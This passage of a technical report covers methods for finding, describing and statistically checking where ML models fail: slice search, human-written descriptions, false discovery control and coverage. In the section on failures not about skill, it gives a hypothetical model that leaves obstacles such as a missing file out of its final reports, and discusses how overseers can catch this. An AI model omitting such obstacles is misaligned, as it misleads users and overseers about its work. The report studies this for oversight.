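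Direct prompting, the simplest method, did best overall and came near 4 in several cases, but it scored only 2.86 for Claude 3 Sonnet. IntegrAI scored around 3 or below, with a best result of 3.25 in any version of the test, so its descriptions usually left out something important. The high scores on MMLU mathematics were easier to get because GPT-3.5 Turbo was weak in all five mathematics subjects. A method only had to name the subjects, without separating weak ones from strong ones.

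Stringham and colleagues also tried adding the tested model's written reasoning to the questions. This had mixed effects and sometimes lowered scores sharply. The score of direct prompting on health questions fell from 3.50 to 2.17. When adding the reasoning lowered scores on MathCAMPS, the descriptions tended to mention a problem's complexity or number of steps instead of its mathematical topic. Difficulty may well have contributed to these errors, but without a scale like ADeLe's, a user can't check whether a problem counts as "complex".

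A person also scored the descriptions from direct prompting, and the scores were close to o3-mini's, with an average difference of 0.05 points. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more, was 0.84 or 0.74 depending on the weights (1 is perfect agreement). This supports o3-mini's scores for direct prompting. Nobody checked its scores for the other three methods this way, and IntegrAI's descriptions have a rather different style ("The region focuses on…"), so its scores are less certain.

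The score doesn't penalise false descriptions, since it counts only the best match for each known group. The researchers also told D5 and IntegrAI how many groups to look for, which a developer with a new model would not know. On the other hand, a method could find a real weakness that spans several school standards and get no credit for it.

The exact scores probably won't carry over to current models, because all the tested models are old. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Claude 3 models are several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026, and GPT-4o, which wrote the descriptions, is not much newer. A current model would probably write better descriptions, but current models also make fewer mistakes on school maths, and those mistakes may have less in common.

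The experiment seems to conflict with the results for EvalTree, because prompting beat IntegrAI's clusters here, while EvalTree's clusters beat TextDiff, which relies on prompting. Part of the reason may be that direct prompting used every error and TextDiff used only a sample of 50. The embeddings also differ. IntegrAI groups the questions themselves, so a fractions problem about a truck driver's fuel may be grouped with other problems about trucks. EvalTree first replaces each question with the skill it needs, so the truck doesn't affect the grouping. Nobody has run EvalTree on Stringham and colleagues' test, so this explanation is a guess.

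### Failures that are not about skill

Models sometimes fail to do things they can easily do. Suppose a developer announces that its new model more often fails to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. The developer also reports that extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduce these omissions. The model can write "I could not find the file", but it doesn't always do so.

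The condition, that something blocks the task, is fairly clear. It is more specific than "the model is sometimes dishonest about its work", and a user can understand it without technical knowledge. However, it is somewhat unclear whether "obstacle" covers cases such as a file that exists but is out of date.

The membership test is harder. An overseer can't tell from the request whether the condition holds, because a user who asks for a summary of twelve sales reports may not know that one is missing. The overseer can't tell from the model's final message either, because the failure is leaving the obstacle out of that message. The overseer has to look at a record of what the model did. A computer can search that record for failed commands and "file not found" errors, then check whether the final message mentions them. This search would miss obstacles that produce no error, such as a file that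 opens normally but contains last year's figures.

"More often" compares the new model with an earlier one but doesn't give an error rate for the region. To decide how many reports to check, an overseer needs to know the share of blocked tasks in which the model doesn't report the problem. "More often" could describe a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. The share probably also depends on the kind of work, so a company would do well to remove a file from a few dozen of its own tasks and count how often the model fails to report that it is missing.

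The action is the strongest part of the description, because it shows developers what to change and takes almost no effort. But the instructions are in the developer's own agent, so a company that uses the model through other software would have to write and test similar ones. The instructions "substantially reduce" omissions but don't eliminate them, so for work where a missing file matters, somebody still has to compare the report with the record.

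## Testing whether a description is true

A failure description can be false because the errors behind it clustered by chance. A model that misses 10% of stop signs will miss six out of twenty in some small group of photos, and a program that searches thousands of groups will find that one. On new photos of the same kind, the model will miss about 10%.

A description can also be false even when the program has found a real weakness, because the words cover different cases from the ones the model gets wrong. Suppose a detector misses stop signs with snow on their faces, and an engineer looking at the photos writes "stop signs in snow". Most signs on snowy streets have clear faces, and the detector finds them. Running the search again on new photos would not reveal this mistake, since it would find the same group and the engineer might write the same words. Testing fidelity requires measuring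 the error rate on new cases that fit the words.

### How often people write true descriptions

Johnson and colleagues measured how often people get such descriptions right. They trained a small image model, ResNet-18, on the everyday photos in COCO and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four groups of photos from Domino and four from PlaneSpot, two methods that cluster images by appearance and by the model's errors. They also took four random samples per kind of photos in which the model had missed the object, for a total of 60 groups.

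Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they saw 20 photos with the model's misses marked in red. They wrote one description of where the model does badly, selected the photos that fit it and rated how hard the group was to describe. The study produced 180 descriptions, three for each group.

The researchers then searched for photos that fit each description and found at least 15 photos for 136 of the descriptions. They called a description correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the class. They measured accuracy on the class using the 100 photos that CLIP ranked closest to a phrase such as "a photo of broccoli".

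| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions | Standard error | Photos that fit the description (average of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |

Overall, 51% of the descriptions were correct. Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant wherever the researchers set the required gap between 10 and 40 points, but PlaneSpot's could easily be due to chance. A company that acted on every description from PlaneSpot would have spent about half its effort on problems that didn't exist or were smaller than it thought.

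The students found the groups from both tools easier to describe than the random errors, but this did not make their descriptions more reliable. For these groups, the number of photos that fit a description had almost no correlation with the size of the accuracy gap (0.08) or with whether the description was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 photos fit, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of these groups.

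The students also often disagreed with each other. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from the tools, such as one that they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they wrote three different descriptions. These figures lean towards agreement, because the researchers counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so, and the annotators disagreed about 22 of the 120 pairs. More than one description of a group may be true, since a model may do badly both on broccoli with cheese and on broccoli in dim light. But an overseer who asks only one person gets one of several plausible descriptions, and it may not be true.

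### Why a clear theme can mislead

Johnson and colleagues think the tools mislead people by looking for groups with many errors, which tends to leave out cases the model got right, as in the example of zebras with people.

Sometimes people describe a weakness that the model doesn't have. Suppose a model finds 83% of all giraffes. The test set contains 200 photos of giraffes with people, and the model finds the giraffe in 170 of them, or 85%. A tool returns 20 of these photos, including 14 of the 30 that the model missed. A student sees people in every photo and an accuracy of 30%, and writes "giraffes with people". The description fits all 20 photos, yet the model does slightly better on giraffes with people than on giraffes in general. The student would need to see the other 180 photos to notice this. Several participants asked for a similar check, and one wanted to retrieve more images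 to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was".

GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues' method, avoids this problem because it tests each description on matching cases that the model got right as well as those it got wrong. In their tests, it rejected the description of a detector as failing on very distant cars, because errors did not consistently increase as cases matched the description more closely. For cars largely hidden by trees, there were too few examples to reach a conclusion. An overseer should record such a description as untested rather than false, because the model may still fail on those cars.

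### How far the study's results apply

The participants were students with some knowledge of machine learning, looking at everyday objects. Radiologists looking at X-rays might notice features that students would miss, or agree more often because they share a vocabulary. The study also covered only one small model. The students had to name a single group each time, although in an earlier trial many people had named two groups joined by "or". Each method supplied only 20 groups, and three descriptions of the same group are not independent, so the standard errors are probably too small.

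The exact percentages also depend heavily on how the researchers found and compared the photos. The share of correct descriptions fell from 51% to 37% when they compared against the model's accuracy on all photos of the class instead of the 100 retrieved ones. This happened because CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first. The model found broccoli in 88% of the retrieved photos but in 58% of all broccoli photos. If it found broccoli in 65% of the photos matching a description, that description would count as correct against the retrieved photos, even though the model does better on the matching photos than on broccoli in general.

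The researchers also tried ranking photos by how much better they fit the description than the plain class name. On five trial descriptions, 75% of the photos found this way fit the words, up from 48%, but the model's accuracy on the fitting photos was only 30%, down from 47%. When the researchers used this ranking for the whole study and compared the results with the full class, 68% of the descriptions were correct. Domino came first and random errors last under all three approaches, so the order of the methods is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

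The photos for the check came from the same test set that the tools had searched. If a group's high error rate was partly luck, some of that luck may have carried over into the check. A company that wants to rely on a description should test it on new data.

### A procedure for checking a description

1. Fix the words and write a short guide to what counts. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required at least one person in the photo, and food either in a person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. People standing near a giraffe without food did not count.
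2. Collect fresh cases that fit, without looking at the model's answers. Otherwise, a doubtful photo is more likely to count as "snowy" if the model missed the sign.
3. Label the correct answer for each case, again without looking at the model's answers.
4. Run the model and compare its error rate with the rate on ordinary cases. Decide beforehand how large the gap has to be.
5. Look for counterexamples, meaning cases that fit the words but that the model gets right.

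The best source for the second step is a random sample in which a person marks whether each case fits. This takes a lot of work if the condition is rare. If 2% of stop-sign photos show snow, finding 40 snowy ones means looking through about 2,000 photos. A search tool such as CLIP is faster, but then the ordinary cases should come from a similar search, as the broccoli photos show.

Counterexamples can show how to improve a description. If the detector finds nearly all the snowy signs with a clear face, "signs with snow on their face" may be a better description. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should show people evidence against their descriptions, because people tend to look for cases that support what they already believe. But a team that revises its description after seeing the results needs new cases to test the revision.

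### How many cases a check needs

Suppose a model is known to be right on 80% of a class. A team collects 40 fresh cases that fit a description, and the model gets 24 of them right, or 60%. The 95% Wilson interval for the true accuracy is about 45% to 74%. The whole interval lies below 80%, so the model seems to do worse on these cases. If the team had only 15 cases and the model got 9 right, the accuracy would still be 60%, but the interval would be about 36% to 80%, which just includes the class average.

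The check with 40 cases shows that a gap exists but doesn't measure its size precisely. The true accuracy could be anywhere from 6 to 35 points below the average. To find out whether the gap is at least 20 points, the team needs many more cases. Even if the model got 120 of 200 right, the interval would be 53% to 67%, so the gap could still be anywhere from 13 to 27 points.

For a class average of 80%, the smallest sample that excludes the average is roughly

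n = 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 / gap)²

if the sample shows exactly the expected gap. But a sample will show a smaller gap than the true one about half the time. A team that wants an 80% chance of a clear result needs about twice as many cases.

| True accuracy on the group | Gap | Cases needed if the sample shows exactly this gap | Cases needed for an 80% chance of a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 16 | about 36 |
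| 70% | 10 points | 62 | about 140 |
| 75% | 5 points | 246 | about 530 |

By this standard, the 40 photos that Johnson and colleagues aimed for are enough to detect a 20-point gap, but their minimum of 15 is too few. A false description is also more likely to seem true in a small sample. If a model is right on 80% of the cases that fit a description, just as on the rest of the class, it has about a 6% chance of getting 9 or fewer out of 15 right, but only a 0.3% chance of getting 24 or fewer out of 40 right.

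These calculations treat the class average as known, which is reasonable if it comes from thousands of cases. If it comes from a small sample, the result is less certain. For example, if the model gets 80 of 100 cases right in the class and 24 of 40 in the group, the gap could be from about 4 to 37 percentage points.

### False discoveries in a large search

A search program tests thousands of descriptions, which makes chance findings much more common. Suppose a program tests 5,000 candidate slices at p < 0.01 on a model whose errors are completely random. About 1% of the slices will pass by chance, so the developer will get a list of about 50 false weak spots, each with a readable rule and a low p-value.

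The actual number of false findings can be far from the average of fifty because many slices overlap. If a few unlucky cases belong to hundreds of slices, many of those slices can pass together, while another dataset might produce hardly any false findings. FreaAI's p-values are also lower than they should be, because its decision trees choose the cut-offs in each rule using the same data that it then uses for the significance test. Ackerman and colleagues left a correction for the number of tests to future work and noted that it may have to allow for overlap. They also warned that small slices are more likely to be artefacts of overfitting.

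Even a short list of tests carries a high risk. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the chance of at least one false positive in m independent tests as 1 − (1 − α)^m, where α is the significance threshold. The paper calculates that at α = 0.05, this chance is over 64% for 20 tests and over 99% for 100. Avoiding every false positive would require such a strict threshold that the search would miss many real weaknesses. Researchers therefore often limit the false discovery rate instead, which is the average share of findings that are false:

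false discovery rate = average of V / max(R, 1)

Here V is the number of false findings and R is the total number of findings. The formula uses max(R, 1) to avoid dividing by zero when a search finds nothing.

Suppose that 100 of the 5,000 slices are real weak spots and that the test detects 80% of them. The other 4,900 slices produce about 49 false findings, so the list contains about 129 slices, of which 38% are not real weak spots. The simplest remedy is to test the listed slices again on fresh data.

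| | Real weak spots found | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the search, at p < 0.01 | 80 | 49 | 38% |
| After a second test on fresh data, at p < 0.01 | 64 | 0.5 | less than 1% |

The second test removes nearly all the false findings but also loses 16 real ones. If the team has to split its existing data to get a fresh set, a 40-case slice will have only about 20 cases in each half, and the test will lose more real findings. The team also can't keep rewriting failed descriptions and retesting them on the same fresh set until they pass, because the set then becomes part of the search.

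If there isn't enough data for a split, a team can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate. The team chooses the share of false findings it can accept, such as 10%, and sorts the slices by p-value from smallest to largest. It then keeps the first k slices, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most 10% × k / 5,000. For k = 60, this limit is 0.0012. If none of the 5,000 slices were real, about six would have a p-value that small by luck, which is a tenth of 60. The older Bonferroni correction guards against even one false finding by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. At an overall level of 0.01, a slice would need a p-value below 0.000002. The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires the tests to be independent or to depend on each other only in certain ways, and overlapping slices may not meet this condition.

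SliceFinder uses α-investing, which doesn't require knowing the number of tests in advance. The search starts with an allowance of false-positive risk, uses some on each test, and regains some with each finding. Chung and colleagues expected most of the real problems to be in the largest slices, which SliceFinder tests first, so they chose to use the whole allowance on each test. This works badly if the early slices are harmless, because little of the allowance is then left for testing the others.

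Chung and colleagues compared the three corrections on census data. α-investing and Benjamini–Hochberg apparently accepted more false slices than Bonferroni but found more of the real ones, and α-investing had slightly the best accuracy overall. The evidence is weak, though, because their paper contradicts itself about Bonferroni's false discovery rate.

For tools that search images, Plumb and colleagues count a group as a false discovery if too few of its images belong to any one true weakness. They could calculate the rate of false discoveries only for artificial images with planted weaknesses, because nobody knows all the weaknesses of a model trained on real photos. The closest substitute comes from Johnson and colleagues, who found that 27% of the checked descriptions from Domino and 51% of those from PlaneSpot were wrong. However, these figures combine errors caused by chance clusters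 with errors caused by poorly chosen words.

### Methods from fairness audits

Statisticians have developed stronger guarantees for the similar problem of checking whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They divided 6,781 people into 58 overlapping groups by race, gender and age. They then flagged groups in which COMPAS wrongly rated people as high-risk at a rate more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. Testing for a gap larger than 5 points, rather than larger than zero, suits an overseer better because even a trivial gap can be statistically significant in a large dataset.

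Cherian and Candès use a stricter standard for declaring that a model works well enough on a group. A false warning mostly costs some unnecessary review, but a false all-clear may leave people unprotected. They therefore calculate limits on the gap that hold for all groups at once:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
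2. Measure how far each group's gap moves from its original value, adjusted for the size of the group, and record the largest movement.
3. Repeat this many times and take the value that 95% of the largest movements stay below.
4. Use this value to set a margin around every group's measured gap, with wider margins for smaller groups.

Because the limits hold for all the groups at once, a team can look at the results, pick the group that worries it most and still trust the limit for that group. The guarantee becomes exact only as the dataset grows, so it is less reliable for small samples.

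*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also flags groups with Benjamini–Hochberg but calculates the p-values differently. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) compares several such tests in simulations, repeating each setting 100 times. One test, CEL, detected more of the truly affected groups than a t-test did, especially when the data were strongly skewed (exponentially distributed). The simulated groups did not overlap, so the results may not carry over to slices from a search. The paper also points out that if no group is truly affected, every flag is false. In that case, a false discovery rate of 10% means a 10% chance that the audit raises at least one false alarm.

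### When a model applies the words

All these tests depend on knowing which cases fit the description. When there are thousands of photos or questions, another model often labels them, and it makes its own mistakes.

Suppose a detector is tested on 10,000 stop signs, of which 200 stand in snow. It misses half of the signs in snow and 2% of the others. A second model labels 170 photos as snowy and is right about 102 of them. The detector misses about 51 of these 102 signs and one of the other 68, so its measured error rate in snow is 31% instead of 50%. The second model also fails to label 98 of the 200 snowy signs, even though 99% of its "no snow" labels are right, because snow is rare in the test set.

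Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, show how to correct for this. Let a be the model's error rate on cases labelled "yes" and b its error rate on cases labelled "no". If y is the share of "yes" labels that are right and n is the share of "no" labels that are right, then

true error rate = (a × n − b × (1 − y)) / (y + n − 1)

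In the example, a is 0.308, b is 0.025, y is 0.60 and n is 0.99, so the formula gives 50%. The researchers discard the result when y + n is close to 1, because the labels then contain almost no information about the condition.

The researchers tested this on a model that had to label photos of celebrities as showing a person. It was right 94.4% of the time but often answered "artifact" when the person wore a hat. CLIP labelled the photos, and the researchers checked 60 images per attribute by hand to estimate how often its labels were right. Since the dataset already had human labels, they could compare the results with the true error rates.

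| Group | Error rate from CLIP's labels | Corrected | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with hats | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Young people with hats | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| People with hats and no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |

CLIP's labels made all three weaknesses look much smaller than they were. CLIP put 7,393 photos in the group of women with hats, but only 2,947 photos belonged there. The correction helped for the first two groups, but for people without beards it replaced an estimate that was 18 points too low with one that was 18 points too high. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that for safety it is better to overestimate an error rate than to underestimate it. That is reasonable when a missed failure could injure someone, but an overseer with a small review budget may waste much of it on an exaggerated weakness.

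Poor labels can also create false descriptions. Without the correction, the search ranked "wearing a hat and pale skin" as the worst group. The correction removed this group because CLIP's labels for pale skin were too unreliable. In street and railway photos, CLIP's "adult" labels were right at least 95% of the time, but its "young" labels were right only 42% to 69% of the time, depending on the dataset. Its "bright clothing" labels were mostly right, but they covered only 23% to 66% of the people who wore bright clothes.

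The simple formula assumes that the model that labels the photos and the detector under test make mistakes independently. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. A dark, blurred photo, for example, may cause both to make mistakes. Their longer formula allows for such links, but it needs separate error rates for correctly and wrongly labelled cases, which takes far more checking by hand.

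The same arithmetic applies when a language model decides whether a question fits a description such as "linear equations in one variable". Its sorting errors are even less likely to be independent of wrong answers if the same model also answers the questions, because a problem it misreads may end up both in the wrong group and with the wrong answer. For a description that matters, people should decide which cases in the final sample fit it. They also need a written guide, because Stringham and colleagues found signs that people applied failure descriptions to questions the wording did not clearly cover.

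## Measuring stability and coverage

A description can pass every test of fidelity and still be a poor basis for a policy. Suppose a lender finds that its model often fails on applicants aged 60 or over whose income is missing, and fresh cases confirm this. If the same search on another month's data would have produced a rule about self-employed applicants instead, then which applicants get a second look depends partly on which month's data the lender used. And if the rule covers 20% of the model's errors, the other 80% go unflagged.

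### Six ways to choose the cases

Ackerman and colleagues tested how many errors different strategies cover and how much that coverage changes with the data. Three of their six strategies combine slices from FreaAI, IBM's search program:

- Set cover adds the slice with the most new errors per new right answer.
- Rank order follows FreaAI's own ranking, which weighs a slice's size against its error rate.
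- Random order adds slices in no particular order.

The other three strategies don't use slices. One flags the cases the model is least confident about, and another flags a random sample. The last flags every case whose correct label is among those the model most often gets wrong, so an overseer couldn't use it on new cases, where the correct label is unknown.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Cases | Error rate | Errors available to each search (approx.) |
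|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 48,842 | 15% | 1,100 |
| Credit cards | Whether a customer fails to pay | 30,000 | 19% | 860 |
| Electrical grid | Whether a simulated grid is stable | 10,000 | 12% | 180 |
| Avila | Which of 12 copyists wrote part of a medieval Bible | 21,867 | 3% | 100 |

The researchers randomly split each dataset ten times. Each time, they trained a random forest on 70% of the cases, built the flagging rules on 15% (the build data) and tested them on the remaining 15% (the evaluation data). They repeated this for a series of review budgets up to 20% and calculated three measures.

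The first measure is the average error coverage as the share of flagged cases grows. If n_i is the share of cases flagged at budget i, m_i is the error coverage there, and K is the number of budgets, then

coverage score = (sum over i from 1 to K − 1 of m_i × (n_(i+1) − n_i)) / n_K

Suppose a strategy flags 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the cases and covers 26%, 42%, 52% and 60% of the errors. Its score is 0.30, while random flagging would score about 0.08.

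The second measure compares coverage on the build data with coverage on the evaluation data:

generalisation error = (sum of (build coverage − evaluation coverage)²) / (sum of build coverage²)

If coverage in the example fell to 18%, 32%, 42% and 50% on the evaluation data, the generalisation error would be 0.04. Its square root is 0.2, so the strategy would typically lose about a fifth of its coverage on new cases.

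The third measure is the variance of coverage between the ten splits. If v_i is this variance at budget i, and q_i is the number of splits in which the strategy produced a usable result there, then

instability = average over all budgets of v_i / √q_i

Ackerman and colleagues then combined the three measures into one score, with a weight of 0.6 for coverage and 0.2 for each of the others. The three slice strategies had the best combined scores on the Adult, credit card and electrical grid data. On Avila, the confidence threshold and the random order of slices scored higher than the rest. The researchers point to Avila's low error rate, which leaves few errors for a search to learn from. That may explain why the confidence threshold did well, but it doesn't easily explain why a random order of slices beat a carefully chosen order.

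The separate measures are less favorable to slices than the combined score. Slice strategies covered more errors than the others on the build data of every dataset except Avila, but the strategies were much closer together on the evaluation data. The researchers take the slice rules' poor generalization as a sign of overfitting. The coverage of slice strategies varied between splits about as much as that of the other strategies, or less. Random flagging was also very stable, but it doesn't help an overseer.

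The authors work for IBM, were testing IBM's method and chose the weights themselves. They measured both coverage and instability on the build data, so with those weights, 80% of the combined score reflects results on the cases used to write the rules. A confidence threshold has only one number to adjust and can hardly overfit, so it would probably do better in a score based on new cases. An overseer who only wants to pick cases for review should compare any set of rules with a confidence threshold on new cases. The rules may still be worth having because people can read them.

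The researchers retrained the random forest for every split, so the model's errors changed along with the test data. Coverage would probably vary less for an overseer with one fixed model. A rule that flags 10% of the build data may also flag 13% of new data. The generalisation error doesn't account for this increase, so a rule can appear to keep its coverage only because it flags more cases than the budget allows.

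### Same coverage, different cases

None of these measures shows whether a strategy flags the same cases each time. Suppose two rule sets, built on different samples, each flag 100 of the same 1,000 cases and cover 42% of the errors, but have only 40 flagged cases in common. Despite their identical coverage, their Jaccard index, which is the number of cases both sets flag divided by the number at least one flags, is 40/160, or 0.25. Two random selections of 100 cases would score about 0.05, so the rule sets overlap more than chance would produce, but 120 of the 160 flagged cases get reviewed under only one rule set.

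This can easily happen when several slices describe the same errors. In the loan example from the section on rules, set cover first chose slice A (age 60 or over and income missing), with 30 errors and 30 right answers. Slice C (age 60 or over and loan above $20,000) was close behind, with 24 errors and 26 right answers. If the model had got two more cases in A right, both outside C, A's ratio of errors to right answers would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.88, and C would have come first with 0.92. With a budget of 60 applications, the lender would then have used C instead of A. Error coverage would have dropped modestly, from 30% to 24%, but the two slices share only 30 of the 80 applications that either one flags.

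Researchers have measured this kind of overlap mainly for rules that predict an outcome, such as a price, rather than a model's errors. The results are still a useful warning because the search methods are similar. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) reports that two splits of COMPAS, a dataset on whether defendants reoffend, led to two rule sets with almost the same accuracy but no rule in common. One set flagged defendants aged 45 or under with a certain risk factor, plus some older men with at least four earlier offences. The other flagged all women with that risk factor, and men only if they were 25 to 45 and had at least ten earlier offences. Only the first set would flag a 30-year-old man with the risk factor and two earlier offences.

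Liu (2025), in *MOSS*, compared several methods on 30 datasets. Each method produced 15 rules on each of ten overlapping samples, and Liu measured how many rules two sets had in common with the Dice–Sørensen index:

index = 2 × rules in common / (rules in set 1 + rules in set 2)

The table shows averages over the 30 datasets. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the rules explain on new data.

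| Method | What it favors in choosing rules | R² | Overlap of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| RuleFit | Accuracy, with a penalty on large weights | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| SIRUS | Rules that recur when the data changes | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| MOSS, high-stability setting | Recurring rules and accuracy | 0.64 | 0.56 |

With FIRE, only about four of the 15 rules would reappear in a second sample. Its overlap ranged from 0.03 on a dataset of 159 car prices to 0.70 on one with 15,000 cases. MOSS explained as much of the variation as FIRE with almost twice the overlap, so accuracy does not always require unstable rules. SIRUS grows many decision trees on resampled data and keeps the rules that appear most often. *SIRUS* (2019) reports an overlap of 0.66 for a set of 22 rules on German credit data.

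These figures may be too high for an overseer who collects new data, because any two of Liu's samples shared about 89% of their cases. But comparing the text of rules can make them look less stable than they are. *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* (2020) notes that two independent samples will almost never produce the same cut-off on a continuous feature. "Income below $20,150" and "income below $20,300" then count as different rules unless someone first groups incomes into bands. *SR4-Fit* (2026) reports overlaps near zero for decision trees and random forests on six datasets, and small differences in cut-offs may partly explain this. FreaAI takes its slices from decision trees, so its users have good reason to check whether such differences are lowering their overlap scores.

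Comparing the flagged cases is usually better than comparing the rules. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) takes a similar approach in causal research to groups of people who respond differently to a treatment. The method forms the groups again on resampled data and calculates a version of the Jaccard index, which divides the number of pairs of cases that both groupings put together by the number that at least one puts together. The same calculation would work for clusters of photos or texts, which have no rules to compare.

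Different descriptions may also reflect the same weakness. *HiBug2* (2025) reports an experiment where fixing a model's errors on one slice of images also improved its performance on slices with some of the same tags. A developer looking for the cause may therefore not mind which of these slices the search returns, but an overseer should, because the choice of slice determines which cases reviewers see.

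A practical remedy is to run the search many times and keep what recurs. *Stable discovery of interpretable subgroups via calibration in causal studies* (2020) describes 60 runs of a method for finding groups that respond differently to a treatment. The full set of groups changed from run to run, but some groups recurred, and it reports only those. An overseer could do the same with 50 random resamples of the test data, apply each resulting rule set to the same held-out cases, and count how often each case is flagged. A case flagged in 45 runs is a much safer choice for a standing policy than one flagged in ten. For written descriptions, the repeated runs should also use different readers, since readers often describe the same photos differently.

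### How many of a language model's errors have a description

Stringham and colleagues also calculated how many of a language model's errors fall into known failure groups, which are the school standards and exam subjects where the model gets at least one in three answers wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5).

| Model and questions | Groups | Errors covered | Errors outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 11.2% | 88.8% |
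| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 37.6% | 62.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 100% | 0% |

The last row is the least useful, although it looks best. The five groups include every mathematics question, so the only advice that follows is not to use the model for these subjects at all. In the other rows, a user who avoided every listed group would still encounter most of the errors.

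Real descriptions would probably cover less, because these groups come from labels people had already written, and a program has to find and word its own. The researchers also chose the groups and measured their coverage on the same questions, which can inflate the result. However, they left out a MathCAMPS standard with 0% accuracy because its error ratio would have been an extreme outlier, and this exclusion would have lowered the measured coverage. Unless the zero came from a marking error, that was the standard users most needed a warning about.

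The evidence on whether such groups stay weak on new questions is more encouraging. Zeng and colleagues used EvalTree, their tree of skills, to find weaknesses on the MATH benchmark, then sorted questions from the CollegeMath benchmark into the same tree. Accuracy on questions that fell under a weakness was again generally below the chosen threshold. EvalTree may have an advantage over FreaAI here because it forms its groups without using the tested model's answers, whereas FreaAI fits its slices to that model's errors.

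### Whether better models leave fewer describable errors

A fixed threshold can by itself produce a drop like the one from 37.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 11.2% for GPT-4o, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that descriptions cover less because models improve. Suppose a model gets 20% of all questions wrong and 40% of those on fractions, an error ratio of 0.67. A better model makes half as many errors everywhere, so it gets 10% of all questions wrong and 20% of those on fractions. Fractions now have an error ratio of 0.25 and disappear from the list, although they still account for the same share of the errors.

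More recent studies don't settle the matter. *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports that models with higher error rates also had more clusters of failures, with a correlation of 0.86, and interprets this as a sign that weaker models fail in more diverse ways. If so, overseers of strong models would have fewer descriptions to learn. But a model that makes fewer errors also gives a clustering program fewer errors to group, and the number of clusters doesn't show what share of the errors they cover.

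*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) reports much higher coverage, with error types that fit 95.2% of 7,049 wrong answers from language models. However, it sorts errors by what went wrong in the answer, not by what kind of question led to it. A developer can learn a lot from a label such as "calculation error", but an overseer can't use it to decide which questions to keep away from the model. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that such categories also depend on how finely researchers divide the errors, and that nobody has measured how well the categories match the model's underlying ways of failing.

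Some errors may also have no useful description. If a model answers the same question correctly in nine attempts out of ten, the question can't explain why the tenth attempt failed. A rule about the input can predict the error rate, but not which attempt will fail. If such errors make up a growing share of the total, descriptions of inputs will become less useful even with perfect search methods.

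A better test would fix the review budget at, say, 10% of the questions and compare the error coverage of successive models on fresh data. That would remove the effect of the threshold and show how many errors a given amount of reviewing would catch, which is what an overseer wants to know.

### Broad and precise descriptions

Coverage and precision are linked by simple arithmetic:

error coverage = share of cases flagged × region error rate / overall error rate

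If a model errs on 5% of cases and the budget is 10%, covering 80% of the errors requires a region error rate of 40%. The budget also limits coverage: the credit card model was wrong in 19% of cases, so a budget of 10% could cover at most 53% of its errors, even if every flagged prediction were wrong. This makes coverage figures hard to compare between models with different error rates.

Suppose 1,000 cases with 50 errors fall into four kinds, and an overseer flags the worst kind first (the numbers are invented):

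| Kind of case | Cases | Errors | Error rate of this kind | Total coverage so far | Error rate of all flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 14 | 35% | 28% | 35% |
| B | 60 | 9 | 15% | 46% | 23% |
| C | 200 | 12 | 6% | 70% | 12% |
| D | 700 | 15 | 2% | 100% | 5% |

Flagging A and B covers 46% of the errors and requires reviewing 10% of the cases. Adding C raises the coverage to 70% but triples the number of cases to review, and only 6% of the added cases are errors. The remaining 30% of the errors are in D, where the model is right 98% of the time. No description of D would be worth acting on, so an overseer has to accept those errors or divide the cases more finely.

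Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, prove a general result about this choice for data made up of regions within which outcomes follow the same pattern, like the four kinds in the table. For any minimum size, a group that differs as much as possible from the average consists of whole regions plus at most part of one more. Several narrow rules joined by "or" will therefore often work better than one broad rule. The paper's experiments use numerical outcomes, such as house values, but the proof also covers outcomes with only two values, such as right and wrong.

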